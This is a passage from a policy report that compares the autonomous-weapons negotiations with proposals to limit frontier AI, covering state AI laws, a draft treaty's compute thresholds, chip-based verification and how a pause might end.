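Leicht's first reason is that movements need a fixed demand, while the useful demands on AI keep changing. If campaigners had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, their demand would already be unworkable. A road safety campaign can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether fewer people are dying, but nobody can observe whether the risk from AI is falling. Leicht expects that a movement without such a measure would drift towards more popular causes, such as jobs, the environment or resentment of technology companies.

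Leicht also thinks organisers would spoil the public support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, partly because they believed opposition to it was spontaneous. Supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed the callers who opposed it if safety donors had paid to organise them. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only if the public can tell the two apart. He doubts it could here, because the same donors would probably fund both. He prefers narrow groups such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse.

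Those who want a movement reply that moderation has already failed. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans, undergo annual audits and be able to shut a model down. Leading AI companies fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Supporters of a movement argue that even modest laws will fail until a pause is a serious political option, and that a clumsy campaign would do little harm as long as it stayed peaceful. The experiments by Simpson and colleagues give the last point some support, but they did not test Leicht's case, in which both groups have the same donors.

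Other supporters of a movement would change its message. In a March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, and the researchers scored each harm by how willing it made people to act. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London that February, drew about 300 people, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. Campaigners could therefore organise people around nearby harms, and experts could turn the pressure into sound rules. This partly supports Leicht's point, because a law about water and electricity might satisfy a public angry about data centres.

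ControlAI's record suggests that what a group demands and how it campaigns are separate choices. It wants one of the strictest bans proposed, yet it has worked largely by meeting politicians, and a team of three persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures. The companies' shift in 2026 had little to do with either kind of movement. Amodei attributes his shift to faster progress and the Hugging Face attack, and Altman also spoke of pacing after the attack.

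### What has become law

The American laws are nearer to the bottom of the grid. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report such incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes slightly further and is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

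These laws follow an approach that Amodei used to favour, in which governments first require transparency and then use what they learn to write stricter rules. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objected that this left no time for two rounds of legislation, since he expected powerful AI within a year or two. By June 2026 he wanted binding rules at once, and his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes governments as very slow to act. Anthropic published a framework with the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would report on their risks at least every six months and hire independent evaluators, with an assignment system to stop them from picking lenient ones.

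The European Union's AI Act combines bans with regulation. It bans a few uses, including social scoring, which is also on the Global Call's list of examples, but it does not apply to military AI. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. Developers must also report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this duty should be read broadly to fit the law's purpose. The power to keep a model off the market resembles part of Amodei's plan, but some lawyers think a research exemption places companies' internal testing outside the Act.

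None of these laws limits how fast companies may improve their models, and none prohibits superintelligence. Legislators have so far adopted the proposals that companies found easiest to accept. In June OpenAI suggested writing the three state laws into federal law and barring states from adding their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic wanted state rules to stand unless Congress passed a law at least as strict as Anthropic's own framework, Quartz (2026) reports. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised legislation, but Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto it.

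### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The two disputes overlapped in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk". Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to resist similar pressure. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, although Google DeepMind had signed the earlier pledge against building autonomous weapons.

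Anthropic's refusal is a voluntary limit on some uses, and it is stricter than anything the United States has accepted in Geneva. It binds only Anthropic, so the Pentagon can get around it by finding another supplier.

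## Which lessons from autonomous weapons carry over to frontier AI

Few writers have compared the two disputes in detail. Matthijs Maas of the Institute for Law & AI covers both in a 2025 book on the global governance of AI, which the law professor Simon Chesterman reviews at length in *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026). Chesterman observes that military AI and advanced AI have mostly had separate communities of experts. In his account, the weapons talks moved slowly mainly because delegates argued over the meaning of "lethal autonomous weapon system" and "meaningful human control". Governments that were better able to field such weapons were less willing to accept even voluntary limits.

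Maas doubts that governments can usefully ban AI techniques, because most have civilian uses and few correspond to a particular harm. Red lines have a better record, but someone has to specify the harm, and he would rather base rules on what a system can do. Chesterman thinks the most important missing rules are red lines against AI that people cannot control or contain. Governments may not adopt such rules until after a disaster, since the big changes in international institutions have usually followed one. For example, governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency after Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

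The plan for a halt led by the United States and China is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite the blinding-laser protocol as a precedent for stopping a dangerous new technology early. They say it falls short because it does not stop anyone from testing a blinding laser or making one by accident, and an accident is what they fear most with superintelligence.

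The five lessons below are this report's inferences from the weapons record, as are the judgements about how well each one transfers. None of these sources tests the record lesson by lesson.

### How the two problems differ

Many countries can build a drone that finds its own targets, but only a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the most capable AI models. CNAS found that arms control is easier when fewer governments have to agree. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to some very complicated treaties partly because there were only two of them. It also helped that those treaties limited what each side built in peacetime, since armies break complicated rules more readily in war. A limit on training AI would likewise need few governments to agree and would apply in peacetime.

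Frontier training also requires thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, and governments can cut off the supply. In 2020 the United States stopped the Chinese company Huawei from getting advanced chips made in Taiwan by restricting the use of American manufacturing equipment.

National laws don't require consensus among states, so California and the European Union could act without Russia's agreement. But a later government can undo an earlier one's rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the trained weights of some advanced models. Chesterman notes that the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule while keeping controls on chips.

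Some AI company leaders are asking for limits, but there was also support for limits in the arms industry. Russell recalls that in 2016 Roger Carr, the chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, called it "fundamentally wrong" to leave decisions to kill to machines and promised that his company would never allow it. Britain still opposed a treaty. Amodei's proposals are much more specific than Carr's promise and concern his company's main product, but a government can ignore them just as easily.

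The last difference is who bears the danger. An autonomous weapon mostly threatens the people its owner sends it to attack, whereas an uncontrollable superintelligence would also threaten its makers. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Russell had tried a similar appeal to self-interest in Geneva, with little effect on the American and British delegations.

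Miotti's argument can persuade only leaders who expect control to fail. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Lennart Finke, 2026) suggests that governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they believed strongly in the danger. John F. Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war. Donald Trump's argument at the UN, by contrast, was about winning the race.

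The remaining considerations count against a limit. Armies gave up blinding lasers because they hardly needed them, but a frontier model is useful for almost everything, including war, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. The United States would also give up its lead over China, which Finke puts at about seven months. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a study of past security agreements, reported early signs that Chinese leaders recognise global risks from advanced AI, but concluded that it was too soon to tell how they would respond to a proposed agreement.

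### Content or legal form first

In November 2026, delegates in Geneva spent much of the last night choosing between "protocol" and "instrument" and hardly discussed which weapons to forbid. By contrast, according to a 2026 analysis from Uppsala University, the states that banned cluster munitions committed to a shared goal before negotiations began and set themselves two years to finish.

The cluster munitions group knew from the start that it was writing a treaty, so its example may not be a reason to settle the content first. In the Group of Experts, nobody knew whether the text would become a treaty, so the United States had good reason to cut words that might one day bind its forces. The weapons talks suggest agreeing on the goal and the legal form early and leaving the details for later.

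Laura Bruun, a researcher at SIPRI, writes on the Red Cross's blog that governments increasingly accept a structure of prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons but still disagree about what to prohibit and what to restrict. Anthropic and OpenAI have reached roughly the same stage on frontier AI, since both want to slow down but disagree about what to measure.

The lesson applies less well to companies than to governments. Legal status may matter little to states at war, as CNAS argued, but companies face courts and fines, so the difference between a law and a pledge matters considerably to them. American legislators who want to slow development would therefore be unwise to treat legal form as a detail.

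### A broad middle against a veto

The two-part approach gave treaty supporters a position that most of the Convention's members could share, but Russia still blocked them by refusing to accept a verb. Campaigners on superintelligence also want a broad alliance. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Keep the Coalition Large*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, that they would welcome people with any view of drone warfare, self-driving cars or AI art. But the organisers of the Global Call listed autonomous weapons as an example of a red line, which may put off people who worry about superintelligence but want their army to have such weapons.

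A broad alliance of governments could fail on frontier AI for the same reason as in Geneva. The United States and China can each in practice block any worldwide limit, even if a hundred other governments outvote them, because most of the leading developers work under their laws.

A moderate coalition has better prospects within a single country. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but the state enacted the milder SB 53 a year later. Trump could veto a federal law, but presidents leave office, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The Convention has no procedure for overriding an objection, so a compromise backed by three-quarters of its members is no closer to adoption than one backed by half.

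### Voluntary rules as a first step

The American declaration of 2023 has not led to binding rules on autonomous weapons, though it apparently has not prevented such rules either, and the United States itself now hardly supports the voluntary approach. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that the United States, China, Israel and Russia refused to sign the latest summit's declaration on military AI.

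Chesterman still sees some value in voluntary commitments. Human rights law grew partly because governments deliberately began with modest commitments that many states could accept. Scher and colleagues also propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, although they eventually want inspectors in data centres.

The treaty banning biological weapons is a warning against this approach. It is binding but has no inspections, and in 2001 major powers blocked a protocol that would have added them. The same powers now resist binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to Uppsala University. If rules on military AI also lack inspections, reporting will stay voluntary and "Every state gives itself an A+". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for an international mechanism to pause training, rejects voluntary measures for frontier AI because the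 economic and political rewards for breaking them are too great.

The American states offer some evidence for both views. Anthropic and other leading companies had published safety frameworks before SB 53 obliged large developers to do so, so a voluntary practice did become law. But publishing a framework burdens a company far less than waiting to use a new model, and Anthropic's voluntary wait is much shorter than the one it wants the law to impose on everyone. Voluntary rules seem to lead to binding ones when the burden is small and a legislature can impose them on companies that lag behind. When the rules are burdensome, or when the laggards must consent to binding ones, as in Geneva, voluntary rules are more likely to take the place of law.

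### Where to negotiate

Campaigners won the landmine and cluster munitions treaties by moving negotiations outside the Convention. Human Rights Watch (2022) recommended the same for autonomous weapons, arguing that clear deadlines and openness to many participants helped the earlier talks succeed. Requiring consensus also tends to weaken a treaty's text. World Politics Review gives the example of the Convention's protocol on incendiary weapons, which forbids firebombing civilian areas but not burning soldiers alive. No government has yet offered to lead separate talks on autonomous weapons.

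The landmine treaty is a poor model for a ban on superintelligence. A country that gives up mines protects its own farmers even if Russia keeps laying them elsewhere. But if anyone outside the ban built a superintelligence that nobody could control, the ban's members would suffer along with everyone else. Stigma would also work too slowly, since it took many years to restrain some of the governments that stayed out of the landmine treaty.

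Members of an AI treaty could pressure outsiders by refusing to sell them chips, an option landmine campaigners lacked. This would work only if the United States, Taiwan and the makers of chip-manufacturing equipment cooperated. A ban therefore depends more on the willingness of a few governments than on whether it is negotiated in Geneva or New York.

The choice of forum matters much more for modest rules. Legislators in Sacramento or Brussels can require audits and incident reports without anyone else's agreement, and companies that want to sell there have to comply. So the advocates' disagreement over treaties need not delay either effort, because supporters of a pause and supporters of audits can each work in the forums where they have a chance of success.

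### The trouble with definitions

Simmons-Edler and colleagues call disagreement over definitions one of the main barriers to regulating autonomous weapons. They cite critics who say the American definition could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. At the other extreme, one influential definition counted only systems that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations without human intervention, which would leave out nearly every weapon in use.

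*The Machines Aren't Waiting*, from the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, blames a lack of political will instead, which fits what happened in 2026 once states had a definition. A vague category can still prolong talks and give reluctant governments an excuse.

The Convention has done better when it has targeted narrow features of weapons. The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation of AWS* cites the Convention's first protocol, which bans weapons that injure mainly with fragments X-rays cannot detect but does not ban ordinary shrapnel.

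"Superintelligence" is vague in the same way as "autonomous weapon". Governments could argue for years over whether the word fits a model that proves hard theorems but writes poor research papers. Developers also couldn't be certain they had crossed the line until after they had done so. These are strong reasons to look for a narrower criterion, and the usual candidate is the amount of computation used to train a model.

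### A training threshold, worked through

Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the calculations that chips perform. Scher and colleagues would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no permission. The questions that delayed a definition of autonomous weapons can also be asked about these thresholds.

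Delegates in Geneva had to choose between defining a weapon by its purpose and defining it by what it can do. The draft treaty defines superintelligence by capability, as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", but nobody could safely test a model for that. Its drafters would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but no one can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They limit the size of training runs instead, and treat any unauthorised run above the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

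Governments also asked whether a definition would cover weapons they already had, such as the Phalanx gun. The threshold for AI would cover existing models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using these models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. The drafters also allow for exemptions, including self-driving cars and medical technology, which are comparable to missile defence in the Geneva talks. Companies would probably soon argue that a large general model was a medical one to get an exemption.

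Both fields also have to decide what counts as one system. Sari raised this question about a sensor, a computer and a launcher that work together only for a moment, and an AI developer could similarly divide training among several sites or stages. The draft counts later fine-tuning as training, and treats chips as one cluster if they share a site or a fast enough connection. It also specifies how to count computation, because chips can do the same calculation at different levels of precision, and requires whichever method gives the higher total.

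The threshold is easier to apply consistently than "meaningful human control" because two inspectors with the same records should arrive at the same number. But it becomes outdated as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate to the proposed limit.

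| Years after the limit takes effect | What a run at 10²⁴ FLOP could match, in FLOP at the original efficiency | Limit needed to hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| **1** | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| **2** | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| **4** | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² |

After four years, a developer could stay within the limit and match a run 27 times the size of DeepSeek's. To prevent this, governments would have to lower the limit almost to the level at which the draft now requires no permission. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. This is why Finke says a cap on computing power alone would not pause AI development. Leicht cites a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold as an example of a fixed demand that is already out of date.

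In response, the drafters would restrict research into better training methods and let the head of a technical body tighten the limit immediately for 30 days. After that, the United States and China would both have to approve the change, which is the Convention's consensus rule with two members. Deadlock in the Convention always leaves weapons unrestricted, but here its effect would depend on the decision. Either government could stop a medium-sized training run by withholding approval, so for those runs a deadlock would favour caution. But either could also refuse to lower the limit, which would then loosen as methods improved.

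### Checking the limit and lifting it

A government can easily change a weapon's software after an inspection, so CNAS suggested regulating something visible instead. Cold War treaties did this when they banned whole classes of missile because outsiders could not tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. For AI, the visible thing to regulate could be chips.

Under the draft treaty, governments would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared site. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden clusters through supply records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Sixteen H100s perform 10²² operations in about a week, so they would take about two years to reach 10²⁴. Anyone cheating would need either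 a much larger cluster, which is harder to hide, or a way to combine many small ones.

Inspectors would still have to know what the declared chips were doing. Engineers have not finished the tamper-resistant devices that might report this automatically, so at first inspectors would need continuous physical access, which would make companies and armies worry about their secrets. Restrictions on research would be harder to check. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and propose interviewing them and protecting whistleblowers. If research continued, ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough for the training that the limit is meant to prevent, and the drafters doubt that anyone could or should monitor those computers. Chips therefore make a limit on training easier to verify than a ban on autonomous weapons, but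 probably only for some years.

Governments would also want to know when the limit would end. Finke examined arms control and environmental treaties, from the 1922 naval treaty to the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found none with specific conditions for ending the treaty altogether. A fixed date is easy to verify, but companies would spend the time until then preparing to race again. A panel of experts could judge the danger better, though governments might reject its verdict. The 2019 roadmap on weapons relied on a date, while the 2025 statement on superintelligence relied on scientific consensus.

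Finke recommends that governments agree to a pause of fixed length and set up an organisation that would specify, when the pause ends, the conditions for going further. Any member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre. This would let governments sign before they agreed on what counts as safe, much as the Convention's members agreed to write an instrument without deciding whether it would be a treaty. Governments would then face the postponed argument at the end of the pause, when companies would be ready to resume training and each government could threaten to leave.
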